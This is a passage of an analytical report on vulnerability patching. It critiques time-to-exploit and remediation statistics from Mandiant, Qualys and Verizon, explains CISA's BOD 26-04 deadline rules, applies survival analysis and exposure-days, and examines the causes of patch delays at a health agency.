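Kutscher takes the negative mean to show that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". It would be easy to conclude that prompt patching has become pointless, because attackers usually arrive first. The mean can't show that. Suppose attackers exploited ten flaws in a year. They used three as zero-days, starting 90, 45 and 12 days before the patch, and the other seven for the first time 1, 3, 5, 8, 14, 20 and 26 days after it:

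mean = (−90 − 45 − 12 + 1 + 3 + 5 + 8 + 14 + 20 + 26) / 10 = −70 / 10 = −7 days

In this invented set, an organization that installed every patch on the day of its release would have been ahead of the first attack on seven of the ten flaws. The median time from patch release to first attack is plus four days. If nobody had discovered the 90-day case, the mean would have been just over plus two days, so one long espionage campaign can determine whether the mean is positive or negative.

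The real data may look quite different. Checking this would require the median or the share of zero-days, but Kutscher reports neither. The number of vulnerabilities used to calculate the mean is also missing.

CISA reported that attackers were using 42% of exploited CVEs on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days. These figures count from disclosure, so the 42% presumably includes all the zero-days, however early the attacks began. The figures are several years old, and the share exploited early has probably grown since.

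It is also unclear which attacks Google's mean covers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) bases its metrics on the company's investigations of targeted attacks between January and December 2025. Organizations usually hire Mandiant after a serious break-in, and its cases include a good deal of espionage, where zero-days are common. If the mean rests on those cases alone, it probably makes attackers in general look faster than they are, though the bias is likely to be smaller if the threat intelligence group drew on wider reporting.

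Recent years may also look faster because some of their flaws haven't been exploited yet. A flaw patched in December 2025 and first exploited in 2027 can't appear in a report from early 2026. If Google groups flaws by the year of the patch, such cases will raise the 2025 mean. The drop from 63 days is too large for this to explain much of it, but the difference between minus one and minus seven days could easily shrink.

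Time-to-exploit also measures only the time to the first attack anywhere in the world, and many victims are attacked later. The three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were all zero-days in internet-facing business software. One was in Microsoft's SharePoint Server, which at least two groups exploited before Microsoft released patches in late July and three more exploited afterwards, according to Help Net Security. A flaw in SAP's NetWeaver was also exploited before its April patch, and several suspected Chinese espionage groups began using it afterwards. Both flaws had a negative time-to-exploit, yet they still worked after the patch against organizations that were slow to install it.

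Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, whether zero-day or known, in 32% of the 2025 investigations in which Mandiant could identify the entry method. Exploits were the largest single category, but most intrusions began another way, such as through a phone call to a help desk or access that another criminal group had already gained.

### Federal deadlines before June 2026

CISA can issue Binding Operational Directives (BODs), which the US government's civilian agencies must follow. The directives don't apply to national security systems or to companies.

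In 2019, BOD 19-02 set deadlines for fixing flaws rated high or critical in severity on internet-facing systems. Severity ratings estimate how much damage a flaw could do and how hard it is to exploit, but they don't reflect whether anybody is exploiting it. In November 2021, BOD 22-01 added deadlines for flaws known to be exploited, which are listed in the new KEV catalog. Agencies got two weeks to fix a listed flaw if its CVE number dated from 2021 or later, and six months if it was older. CISA could shorten the six months when the danger was great, as it did for the 2016 Windows kernel flaw, which agencies had three weeks to fix.

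An agency that couldn't install the fix in time had to take the machine off its network or isolate it. CISA granted no waivers. Agencies had to report their progress, but those that missed the deadlines faced no penalty, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

In February 2026, CISA issued BOD 26-02, which orders agencies to find and replace unsupported edge devices, the firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways between an organization's network and the internet. These devices are attractive targets because attackers can reach them directly and because, as Kutscher notes, they typically can't run the monitoring software that would detect a break-in on a PC. The directive doesn't cover unsupported Windows servers inside the network.

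### The rules of June 2026

BOD 22-01 gave a web server open to the whole internet the same two weeks as a laptop in a locked office. On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced it, along with BOD 19-02, with a directive that takes the machine into account. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the time limit depends on four questions:

- Can strangers reach the machine from a public network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
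- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does exploiting it give the attacker total control, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out which of its machines strangers can reach. Four questions with two answers each give 16 combinations. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists a time limit for each, and they reduce to a fairly simple pattern:

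| Which conditions hold | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
| In the KEV catalog, alone or with one other condition | 14 days |
| Exposed, and either automatable or giving total control | 14 days |
| Automatable and giving total control | 60 days |
| Only exposed, or only automatable | 60 days |
| Only giving total control, or none | Next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild |

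When a flaw with a three-day limit is in the catalog and gives an attacker total control, the agency must also carry out a "forensic triage" to see whether someone has already broken in. Installing the patch wouldn't remove an intruder who got in beforehand.

The invented file-sharing flaw from the start of this report shows how quickly a limit can change. Suppose a federal agency has the flaw on an internal file server that strangers can't reach from the internet. The attack is easy to automate, because the attacker only has to send a message, and it gives total control. Two of the four conditions therefore hold, and the limit is 60 days. A publicly posted exploit doesn't change the limit, because that isn't one of the conditions. If CISA then receives evidence of an attack and lists the flaw on Friday 18 December 2026, a third condition holds, and the agency has to patch the server and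 finish the triage by Monday. The weekend counts because the limits run in calendar days, according to InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04*. If strangers could reach the server, the limit would have been three days from the start.

A flaw that lets an ordinary user of an office laptop become its administrator gives total control, but an attacker must first get onto the laptop some other way, so CISA might rate the flaw as not automatable. If no other condition holds, an agency may leave the flaw until the laptop's next major upgrade. If CISA lists the flaw, the limit becomes 14 days. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) wrongly states that the limit is three days for any listed flaw that gives total control, whether or not the machine is exposed or the attack automatable.

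The laptop flaw also shows the scheme's main weakness. Attackers often combine flaws, using one to enter a network and another to take control of a machine inside it, as CISA warned on its BOD 22-01 page. Under the new rules, an agency can leave the second flaw open for years, as long as nobody has reported an attack that used it. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA analysed, 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day limit and 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

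A federal network could therefore meet every deadline and still be far from fully patched. Windows machines will often be patched beyond what the rules require, because Microsoft's monthly updates are cumulative. An administrator who installs one to fix a single urgent flaw also fixes the others it covers.

The automation question could become harder to answer as AI improves. Under CERT/CC's definition, a vulnerability is automatable if attackers can reliably automate every step from finding a target to running the exploit. An AI agent that adapts an exploit to each machine might make some vulnerabilities automatable that aren't today. FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for government use, has told providers to assume that an attack is automatable unless they have evidence that it isn't (FedRAMP, 2026). Under that assumption, CISA's table would give the laptop flaw a 60-day limit.

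### Whether three days is realistic

CISA's implementation guidance sets a schedule for the three days. Within two hours of a listing, an agency should work out whether it has to do a triage. By the end of the first day, it should have saved the contents of the affected machines' memory and then installed the patch. Saving the memory comes first because restarting a server to finish the update clears it, which could destroy evidence of a break-in. Analysis takes up the second day, and a written report is due by hour 72, according to Inside Privacy.

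Wiley Rein's lawyers call the time limits "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA, said on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could patch in three days, and he expects such deadlines to be frequent. Chris Butera of CISA had in effect already answered these objections by pointing to the 1% figure and the time agencies will save on deferred flaws.

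Both may be right. Tenable describes the 1% as a share of vulnerability instances, which measures the amount of work but not how often it comes up. For an agency with a million open instances, 1% would be 10,000. Those might come from one flaw on 10,000 machines, which would mean one round of urgent patching, or from 100 flaws on 100 machines each, which could mean a three-day deadline twice a week. CISA hasn't published the number of separate flaws.

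### Whether deadlines speed up patching

Nobody knows yet how well agencies comply with the new limits, because they had until 7 December 2026 to start following them. CISA began applying the limits in the catalog before that date. The old flaws it added in August included a 2019 SQL Server flaw with a three-day limit and a 2015 Linux flaw with a two-week limit, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

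The evidence from the BOD 22-01 years that deadlines work is thin. Bitsight, a company that rates organizations' security by scanning them from the internet, found in 2024 that federal agencies met the KEV deadlines more often than other organizations did. The deadlines may be the reason, but agencies also had to report their progress, and CISA scanned their systems and sent them the results. Agencies may also have patched faster than other organizations before 2021. Bitsight's scans don't reach most internal machines, where administrators have less reason to hurry.

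Organizations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon figures quoted by CyberScoop. These figures don't suggest that listing a flaw has much effect without an order to fix it. Most of the organizations had no legal duty to meet CISA's deadlines, so the decline doesn't show that the deadlines failed. It could also reflect a longer list in 2025, or flaws that were harder to fix.

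BOD 22-01 happened to allow a better test of whether deadlines speed up patching. It gave agencies six months to fix a listed flaw with a CVE number from late 2020, but two weeks for one from early 2021, even if the two were equally dangerous and affected the same product. If deadlines matter, agencies should have fixed the 2021 flaws much faster than the 2020 ones, while organizations outside the government should have fixed both at about the same speed. CISA required agencies to report the status of every listed flaw, so it should have the federal data.

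Cloud providers can lose their FedRAMP certification if they still don't follow FedRAMP's version of the new rules after 7 March 2027, whereas BOD 22-01 had no penalty for agencies that patched late. If the providers patch much faster than the agencies, the threat of losing government business may be part of the reason, though cloud companies also tend to have newer systems and more automated updates.

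## How long known vulnerabilities stay open

CISA's deadlines bind federal agencies, but most organizations can patch when they like. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) is the largest published measurement of how long they take, and it draws on records from the company's vulnerability scanners. In the year to October 2025, 35% of vulnerability instances on Qualys customers' machines were still open four weeks after CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog.

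Other published figures for how long organizations take to patch include 9, 13 and 43 days. These figures measure different things from different starting points, and most exclude machines that were never patched.

### Averages and survival curves

Suppose ten office PCs have the invented file-sharing flaw on 10 November 2026, the day Microsoft discloses it. Administrators patch six of them, after 3, 5, 6, 9, 14 and 23 days. The other four are still unpatched on day 90, when somebody writes a report. For the six patched PCs, the average time to patch is 10 days and the median is 7.5. Although 40% of the PCs have been vulnerable for three months, a manager who saw only these averages could conclude that the company patches in ten days.

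Nobody can calculate the true average yet, because the last four fixes haven't happened. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that observation ended before the event occurred. We know only that each of the four will take longer than 90 days. If administrators patched all four on day 91, the average would be 42.4 days, and any later fix would raise it.

Survival analysis keeps the censored cases. Medical researchers use it for trials that end while some patients are still alive. If T is the time from the starting event to the fix, the survival function is

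S(t) = P(T > t)

which here means the share of instances still open t days after the starting event. For the ten PCs, S(7) is 70%, and S(28) and S(90) are both 40%. The median for all ten is the day S(t) falls to 50%, which is day 14, nearly twice the median for the closed cases.

Machines also drop out of sight. Suppose one of the four unpatched PCs stops reporting to the scanner on day 10. If we count it as open from then on, S(28) stays at 40%. If we count it as patched, S(28) is 30%. The standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which at each fix looks only at the machines still under observation:

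S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all fixes up to day t

Here dᵢ is the number of machines fixed on a given day and nᵢ is the number that were open and under observation just before those fixes. The first four fixes lower S(t) to 60%. On day 14 only five open PCs are still reporting, so the fifth fix lowers S(t) to 60% × 4/5 = 48%, and the sixth lowers it to 48% × 3/4 = 36%.

### Four years of KEV flaws

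Qualys analysed 1.01 billion instances of CVEs in the KEV catalog. Each yearly cycle runs from November to October, to match the reporting year of Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). The *2026 DBIR* (2026) published a shorter version of the analysis. Qualys measures time from the day CISA lists the flaw, and counts instances that organizations had already fixed as closed on day zero.

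| Cycle ending in October | Instances | Open at day 7 | Day 28 | Day 91 | Day 182 | Day 364 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.7 million | 61.5% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 25.8% | 18.0% |
| 2023 | 120.8 million | 70.7% | 34.8% | 19.4% | 11.7% | 7.3% |
| 2024 | 295.8 million | 60.0% | 27.0% | 14.6% | 9.2% | 5.1% |
| 2025 | 527.3 million | 68.1% | 35.0% | 20.6% | 13.4% | 9.0% |

The 2025 cycle was worse than 2024 at every milestone. It was better than 2022 from day 28 onward, but 2022 is a poor baseline because CISA had only just launched the catalog. Over the four cycles, the share open at day 28 fell by nearly ten points. The foreword to Qualys's report says the share open at day 30 "has worsened" as volume grew, which is true of the last year but not of the full period.

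The number of instances open at day 28 rose from 30.6 million in the 2022 cycle to 184.3 million in the 2025 cycle, because the total number of instances grew almost eightfold.

Like Lansweeper's counts, these figures probably make patching look somewhat better than it is, because they come from paying customers and from machines the software can reach. Qualys also left out records marked as ignored or disabled, but a flaw that an administrator has told the scanner to ignore is usually still on the machine. Flaws may also return after they are fixed. Qualys's software has a "re-opened" status, which appears in the settings Voicu and Fouque use to import Qualys records into Elastic's software, but Qualys doesn't explain how the study treated instances that came back. Many organizations patch KEV flaws first, so flaws outside the catalog, including those with public exploits, probably stay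 open longer.

The curves also pool all products and weight each instance equally, so a flaw in a program that runs on millions of PCs counts far more than one in a network device that each company has a few of. The median time to close one flaw in Cisco's IOS XE, which runs on network equipment, was 232 days, but such cases barely affect the total. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), from another company that supplied data to Verizon, compares product categories instead. In nearly all of them, more than half of the affected machines remained unfixed. This comparison gives a category of rarely used tools as much weight as a category of common ones, which may explain much of the gap between its results and the 9% in the table.

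### How far to trust the end of the curve

About 47 million instances of known vulnerabilities were still open at day 364 in the 2025 cycle. Qualys calls them "structural residue" that normal work will not clear, and Verizon writes that organizations are "simply not" going to address them any time soon. The main evidence for this is that the share still open barely fell late in the cycle, from 9.7% at day 280 to 9.0% at day 364.

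But most of these flaws could not have been tracked for a full year. The analysis appeared in May 2026, so a flaw that CISA listed in August 2025 could have been followed for about nine months at most. Qualys acknowledges that flaws listed late were observed for less time and says this can make the end of the curve look "modestly better than reality". It could look better or worse, depending on how the analysts treat an instance that is still open when observation ends, as with the PC that stopped reporting.

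The totals suggest that they counted such instances as open from then on, which would make the curve look worse. In the 2025 cycle, 47.3 million instances were open at day 364 and 47.1 million were open when observation ended. The numbers should be this close if hardly any instances were observed beyond a year and unfixed ones were carried forward as open. The curve's flat tail would then be mostly a result of the method, because almost nobody was still recording fixes that late.

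The older cycles had longer to run, and there the instances open after a year were not all stuck:

| Cycle | Open at day 364 | Open when observation ended | Share closed in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.3 million | 7.6 million | 38% |
| 2023 | 8.8 million | 4.9 million | 44% |
| 2024 | 15.1 million | 10.7 million | 29% |
| 2025 | 47.3 million | 47.1 million | less than 1% |

The 5.1% for the 2024 cycle is therefore a better estimate of the share that stays open for a year than the 9.0% for 2025. The true 2025 figure could be between the two, or slightly outside that range. The figures for day 7 and day 28 are much more reliable, because only flaws listed in the last few weeks would have been tracked for too short a time.

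The discrepancy is larger at three months. In the main part of Qualys's report, which uses calendar years, the 2025 figure for instances still open 90 days after listing is 11.9%. The appendix, which uses the November-to-October cycle, gives 20.6% at day 91. Qualys says the two versions "may differ slightly", but moving the window by two months should not nearly double the result. The main text refers to "critical" KEV flaws, so it may cover a smaller group. Until Qualys explains the difference, one can say only that roughly 12% to 21% of instances were open after three months.

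### Why the times to patch range from 9 to 43 days

Qualys reports that the median time to closure in the 2025 cycle was 9 days from detection and 13 days from the KEV listing. Both medians cover only instances that were eventually closed.

For all instances, the median can be read off the survival curve. S(t) was 68.1% at day 7 and 35.0% at day 28, so it passed 50% somewhere in between. A straight line between the two points gives

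7 + 21 × (68.1 − 50)/(68.1 − 35.0) = 18.5 days

Survival curves usually fall fastest at first, so the true figure is probably slightly lower, and about 18 days is a reasonable estimate. The same calculation for the 2024 cycle gives about 13 days. By this measure, organizations took roughly five days longer to fix half of the instances than they had a year earlier.

Verizon's 43 days is the time to fix a flaw completely, from when a scanner first detects the CVE in an organization until the last affected machine is patched. Verizon takes the median for each of 10,597 companies, then the median of those medians. In the ten-PC example, the flaw would still count as open on day 90.

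| Figure | Clock starts at | Clock stops when | Cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | Detection | One machine is fixed | Instances still open |
| 13 days | KEV listing | One machine is fixed | Instances still open |
| About 18 days | KEV listing | One machine is fixed | None |
| 43 days | Detection | Every machine in the organization is fixed | Flaws not yet fixed everywhere |

The 43-day median covers only the KEV flaws that were completely fixed, so it underestimates how long a complete fix takes. Most KEV flaws in the data never got a complete fix, and there would be no median if they were included. IT Brew's *By the numbers* (2026) describes the 43 days as the median time IT staff took "to patch a KEV", but it isn't how long a typical machine stays vulnerable.

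The figure rose from 32 days the year before. This is some evidence that the last machines are taking longer to patch, but a change in which flaws organizations fully patched could also explain the rise.

Older figures have the same problem. According to Verizon's 2024 edition, as quoted in the vendor blog post *5 Days to Patch* (2024), organizations took almost two months to fix half of their critical KEV vulnerabilities. The Qualys curve for roughly the same period passes 50% after about 19 days, so comparing "almost two months" with 18 days does not show that patching became three times faster.

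### The 26% that organizations fixed completely

As the previous section mentioned, Verizon found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025. In the Qualys data, organizations closed 91.1% of KEV instances in the 2025 cycle. These percentages aren't directly comparable because Verizon's is a share of flaws and Qualys's is a share of instances.

Verizon counts each CVE once for each organization that has it, however many machines are affected, so a flaw found in 300 organizations makes 300 cases. A case is "remediated" only if the organization has patched every instance, "partially remediated" if it has patched some, and "unremediated" if it has patched none. Verizon counted 515,170 cases across more than 13,000 organizations. These included any flaw the scanners found, old or new, that CISA had added to its KEV list by the end of 2025.

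| Status | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Every instance patched | 38% | 26% |
| Some instances patched | 50% | 58% |
| No instance patched | 12% | 16% |

The middle row is what remains after subtracting the other two. It is the largest group in both years, so the most common outcome is that an organization patches some of its machines and misses others. Zafran's *Patches take weeks. Exploits take hours* (2026) wrongly says that only 26% of KEV "instances" were fully remediated. Verizon wouldn't count the flaw in the earlier example as fully remediated, even though 390 of the 400 machines were patched.

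The share of instances closed can be much higher than the share of organizations that have closed all of theirs, even when each organization has few affected machines. If every instance had a 91.1% chance of being closed, independently of the others, an organization with 14 affected machines would have a 27% chance (0.911¹⁴) of having closed every instance. Real failures cluster on neglected machines, so it would take more machines for the chance to fall that low, but many large organizations have thousands.

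Verizon's measure is often more useful for assessing the risk from an attacker inside a network, because a single unpatched machine may be enough. In 74% of cases, at least one machine still had the flaw. An attacker could not necessarily have used it, since the machine may have been out of reach or protected in some other way.

The 26% was also measured at the end of the year, so an organization that discovered a flaw in mid-December had two weeks to patch every copy. The median organization had 16 KEV flaws, but dividing the cases by the number of organizations gives an average of nearly 40, so a minority must have had very many and weighs heavily in the result. Those organizations probably have the largest networks, where patching the last copy is hardest, so a small firm may well do better than 26%.

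### Whether the workload outgrew patching capacity

Qualys and Verizon both think patching got worse in 2025 because more flaws arrived than organizations could handle, even though they patched as fast as before. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), by the head of Qualys's research unit, reports that the median time from detection to closure stayed at 9 days while the number of vulnerability instances rose by 78%.

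The 9-day median can't support the first half of this claim because it covers only closed instances, so machines that nobody patches don't affect it. Qualys also cites a drop in the average for closed instances from 32.0 to 23.6 days and concludes that organizations "moved faster in Year 4 than in any prior year", but the 2025 cycle had less time to accumulate slow fixes. If we had stopped watching the ten PCs on day 10, the average would have been 5.75 days instead of 10, even though nobody patched faster.

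Measured from the KEV listing, even the median for closed instances got worse, rising from 10 days to 13. The same is true of the share still open after a week, but here the choice of clock matters a great deal:

| Open after 7 days | 2024 cycle | 2025 cycle | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From KEV listing | 60.0% | 68.1% | +8.1 points |
| From detection | 58.3% | 60.2% | +1.9 points |

Most of the first-week decline disappears when time is counted from detection. One possible reason is that CISA now lists flaws sooner after publication, by 3.5 days at the median in Rapid7's data. If that change fell between the same two cycles and organizations patched just as fast after publication, a count from listing would have started that much earlier. The time to close half of the instances would then have risen from about 13 days to about 17, close to the 18 observed. A smaller share of instances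 would also have been fixed before listing, and that share did fall, from 16.6% to 12.1%.

Earlier listings explain little of the six-point rise in the share of vulnerabilities still open at day 91. Between day 28 and day 91 of the 2024 cycle, the open share fell by only about 0.2 points a day, so a 3.5-day shift accounts for less than one point of the rise. Incomplete observation may account for some of the rest, but organizations probably did leave a larger share of machines unpatched for months.

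It is unclear whether the larger workload caused the poor results in 2025. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of instances rose by 145%, yet the share still open fell at every milestone. Organizations also closed 480.2 million instances in the 2025 cycle, 68% more than the year before. If their capacity has a limit, it isn't a fixed number of instances. Organizations may have had spare capacity in 2024 and run out of it in 2025, but one bad year is little evidence for that.

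Instances are also a poor measure of patching work, because one cumulative Windows update can close several on the same PC. The number of different KEV flaws per organization is a better measure, though still imperfect. Verizon's median rose from 11 to 16, or 45%, which would account for more than half of the 78% growth in instances. The rest, a further increase of about 23%, could come from more affected machines per flaw.

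Those extra machines may not be new. The main text of Qualys's report attributes the four-year growth to "both rising vulnerability volume and broader organizational coverage". The appendix says the number of organizations "grew modestly" and concludes that each organization had more exposure. But it later says a change between the first two cycles occurred because "the instrumented population broadened". Verizon says the number of organizations "did not vary significantly" from year to year.

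These statements can all be true if customers extended their scanning to more of their machines. A company that scanned 5,000 PCs in 2022 and 20,000 in 2025 would report about four times as many instances of the same flaw, even if no more of its machines had the flaw than before. If the added machines had been poorly maintained, they would also have raised the share left open. Qualys hasn't published the number of organizations or machines in each cycle, so outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from wider scanning.

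Tod Beardsley accepts the capacity explanation in runZero's *Beyond bugs* (2026) and thinks organizations "hit maximum capacity in 2024". Dataminr's *What the 2026 Verizon DBIR is really telling CISOs* (2026) attributes the same figures to "prioritization, not capacity". Dataminr sells threat information that helps companies set priorities, and Qualys sells automated patching, so each company's diagnosis suits its own business. If poor priorities were the cause, organizations would probably be fixing other flaws while KEV flaws waited. A curve for flaws outside the catalog would help check this, but neither Qualys nor Verizon has published one.

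The best test would follow the same machines in the same organizations through both years. If capacity is the problem, patching should have slowed most in the organizations whose number of KEV flaws grew most. Qualys presumably has the data for this. For now, the decline after the first month seems real, and a heavier workload is a plausible but unproven cause.

Verizon suggests that there may be a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast organizations can do it. In all four cycles, 58% to 64% of instances were still open a week after detection, and Verizon infers that organizations "at their very best" fix only 30% to 40% in that time. But the figure is an average over good and bad performers, so it can't show what the best can do. In Qualys's own data, the median closing time is under 14 days for some flaws in PC software and several months for some infrastructure flaws. A mixture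 of the two can keep the average stable for years even if there is no physical or organizational limit.

### Exposure-days and Follina

A median gives no weight to how long the slowest cases last. To capture this, Qualys multiplies the number of vulnerable machines by the number of days each stays exposed. It calls the result "Risk Mass" and measures it in exposure-days. If N machines are vulnerable at the start, then

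exposure-days = N × (area under the survival curve)

If a survival curve runs until the last fix, the area under it is also the average time a machine stays open. The measure is therefore the ordinary average, with the unpatched machines included, multiplied by the number of machines. For the ten PCs, it comes to 420 exposure-days by day 90, with 60 from the six patched PCs and 360 from the four unpatched ones.

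Qualys uses the example of Follina (CVE-2022-30190), a flaw in a Windows diagnostic tool that attackers could trigger with a specially built Word document. More than 6,000 organizations in the data had the flaw, with an average of about 400 vulnerable machines each. Attackers were already using it 30 days before disclosure, so an average organization had about 12,000 exposure-days (400 machines × 30 days) before defenders knew of the flaw.

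After disclosure, 79% of the machines were still open at day 7, 57% at day 14 and 42% at day 23, or 316, 228 and 168 machines. The area under this part of the curve can be approximated by multiplying the average number of open machines in each interval by its length:

| Interval | Average number open | Days | Exposure-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 to 7 | 358 | 7 | 2,506 |
| Day 7 to 14 | 272 | 7 | 1,904 |
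| Day 14 to 23 | 198 | 9 | 1,782 |
| Total | | 23 | 6,192 |

This agrees with Qualys's figure of about 6,200. The slow decline after day 23 adds about another 14,600 exposure-days. About 65 machines were still vulnerable at day 91, and 15 were still vulnerable after a year. The total for an average organization is about 33,000 exposure-days.

Faster patching could not have prevented the first 12,000 exposure-days. Of the roughly 20,800 exposure-days after disclosure, 70% came after day 23, when administrators had already patched more than half of the machines. An organization would have reduced its exposure to Follina after disclosure more by finding the forgotten machines than by completing the first round of patching a few days sooner.

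Exposure-days measure the opportunity for attack, but the danger to an open machine can change from day to day. According to Qualys, Follina was used first by espionage groups, then by Russian military intelligence after disclosure, and later by ordinary criminals and ransomware groups. The measure also treats one machine open for 400 days as equal to 400 machines open for one day. An attacker who needs only one way in would much prefer the first, which allows 400 days to find it.

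Attackers still exploit many old flaws. Verizon found signs of exploitation within the past year for 991 of the 1,526 flaws in the KEV catalog as of February 2026. For nearly half of the 991, sensors detected attacks on an average of 96% of days, and four-fifths of that group had CVE numbers registered before 2024. But in Verizon's model, the chance that a flaw will be exploited again in the next 30 days halves after about a month without attacks, and after a year without them it is about the same as for a flaw that was never exploited.

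Qualys also compared patching times with the date of the first known attack for 52 KEV flaws and found that the average organization was slower than the attackers in 88% of cases. Attackers exploited 29 of the flaws on or before the day of disclosure, which left organizations no time to patch first. Attacks on the other 23 began later, but the average organization was still too late for about 17 of them. One of these was a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software, which attackers first exploited 71 days after disclosure. Organizations took a median of 125 days to close it and an average of 242.

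Qualys chose the 52 flaws for their complete record of exploitation, and such flaws tend to be well known, so they are not a random sample. The first attack hits only a few organizations, so patching on day 100 may still be in time for most. But with WebLogic, a patch was available more than two months before the first known attack. Half of the vulnerable instances that organizations eventually fixed were still open nearly two months after that attack.

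## Why some machines are patched late or never

Many organizations left the WebLogic patch uninstalled for months, although installing a patch rarely takes more than a few hours. Most of the delay comes from the work around the installation. At an Australian health agency, 42% of the recorded reasons for late patching involved people waiting for one another or for information. Servers and network equipment usually wait much longer than office PCs. Some machines never get a patch because they depend on software or equipment that can't move to a newer version of Windows.

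### One patch in a hospital system

*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) is a study of a state government health agency that paid an American company to patch the operating systems of its 1,500 servers. Staff from both organizations met every two weeks and tracked outstanding tasks in a spreadsheet. The researchers analysed the entries from October 2016 to May 2021 and sat in on 66 of the meetings.

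The agency set a deadline for each stage, counted from the patch's release. The table shows these deadlines for the invented file-sharing flaw, which Microsoft patched on 10 November 2026, and each stage's share of the late tasks in the study.

| Stage | Deadline | Share of late tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Download the patch, scan the servers, set priorities | 17 November | about 16% |
| Test the patch | 24 November | 15% |
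| Install it and restart | 8 December | 54% |
| Check the result and fix any problems | By the next monthly round | 15% |

A server patched on 8 December would still be on time, four weeks after disclosure and three weeks after somebody posted the exploit. The agency allowed only 48 hours for patches it considered critical and high-risk.

Administrators need to know which servers have a flaw before they can patch it. The two organizations had no shared online record of their servers, so the teams had to ask one another for current details. In June 2018 they added a task to replace old versions of Internet Explorer on Windows Server 2008 machines. They allowed a week for it, but it took 11 months. In October the contractor still had to provide a list of the affected servers, and somebody had to confirm that the agency had approved the price.

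Staff then scan the servers and decide what to fix first. Scanners miss some flaws. At the agency, scan reports sometimes arrived late, which delayed the later stages.

Next, administrators try the patch on test machines to see whether the organization's own programs still run. One of the contractor's employees said not every system had a test environment, so staff did some testing on live servers. When a patch fails, the cause may be a missing setting on the server or a fault in the patch itself, and staff can spend a long time looking for their own mistake before they ask the vendor. Late tasks in assessment and testing had the longest delays, 3.6 months on average.

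The hospital or department that uses a server also has to agree to a time for patching it. In May 2019, staff noticed that one server's full backup was running during its patch window, from midnight to 3 a.m., and slowing the installation. They suggested 6 to 9 a.m. instead, but five weeks later nobody on the business side had replied.

Organizations also forbid changes at certain times of the year. In 2019 a freeze from 15 November to 3 December pushed back the November patches for the medical-records servers, and the teams cancelled the December round. Microsoft released its December patches on the 10th, so those servers presumably did not get them until January.

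The usual maintenance window was four hours, which may be too short for a patch that needs several restarts. On one day in May 2017, staff had completed only 72.9% of the scheduled installations by 11:20 a.m. and had to arrange two more windows. Restarts also interrupt service. Even when staff had approval to patch the ambulance service's systems, they called the ambulance service first in case it was in the middle of an operation. Some of the agency's servers had no backup to take over while they restarted.

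Finally, somebody has to check that the patch is working. An administrator who forgets to restart the server leaves it vulnerable. The checks also need to cover the rest of the system. After one round of patching, the agency's customers reported that their printers had stopped working, and the contractor hadn't noticed.

### What the delay counts show

The spreadsheet contained 268 tasks, of which staff had closed 232. The researchers found that 132 of the closed tasks were late and 57 were on time, and they excluded the rest as duplicates, incomplete or irrelevant. They recorded 417 reasons for the late tasks, or about three for each. The most common reasons were poor coordination (24.9%), late information (16.8%), the complexity of the patches (13.7%) and work that needed human expertise (13.4%).

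Limits on downtime account for only 6%, but restarts probably caused more of the delay than that. Hospitals were reluctant to give permission because of the downtime, and the study counts the wait for their permission as a coordination problem.

These figures don't show that the agency installed more than half of its patches late. Each task was a row in the spreadsheet, which might be a patch, a browser upgrade or a change to the procedure, and routine patches that went in without trouble may not have had their own rows. The figures may also understate delays, because the researchers had to leave out the 36 tasks that were still open, some of which may have been the slowest.

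Coordination is also likely to be harder when one organization owns the servers and another patches them. A company with a single IT team would probably lose less time to coordination, but it would still have to test patches and schedule restarts. The study is better evidence of what can delay a patch than of how often each cause occurs elsewhere.

### Two teams with the same average delay

Maintenance windows and freezes mean that many organizations install patches only on fixed dates. Omelchenko (2026), in *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model*, argues that an average delay hides the effect of those dates. If an organization patches every T days and each time reaches a fraction α of the machines that still need the fix, the average wait is

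mean = T/2 + T × (1 − α)/α

The first term is the average wait for the next date. The second is the extra time for machines that miss one or more dates.

Suppose team A patches every 60 days and reaches every machine. Its average wait is 60/2 = 30 days. Team B patches every 30 days but reaches only two-thirds of the remaining machines each time, so its average is 15 + 30 × (1/3)/(2/3) = 30 days. Team C has no fixed dates and works steadily through its machines, so the share still open after t days is e^(−t/30), which also gives an average of 30 days. If patches come out at random points in each team's schedule, these are the average shares of machines still open:

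| Days after the patch | Team A: every 60 days | Team B: every 30 days | Team C: steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 88% | 84% | 79% |
| 30 | 50% | 33% | 37% |
| 60 | 0% | 11% | 14% |
| 90 | 0% | 4% | 5% |

For team A, the 50% at day 30 means that half of the flaws are open on every machine and the other half on none, not that each flaw is open on half of the machines. With 400 machines, a flaw whose patch comes out the day after a patching date stays open on all of them for 59 days, or 23,600 exposure-days. If the patch comes out the day before, the flaw stays open for one day, or 400 exposure-days. Team C has about 12,000 exposure-days for every flaw, which is also team A's average.

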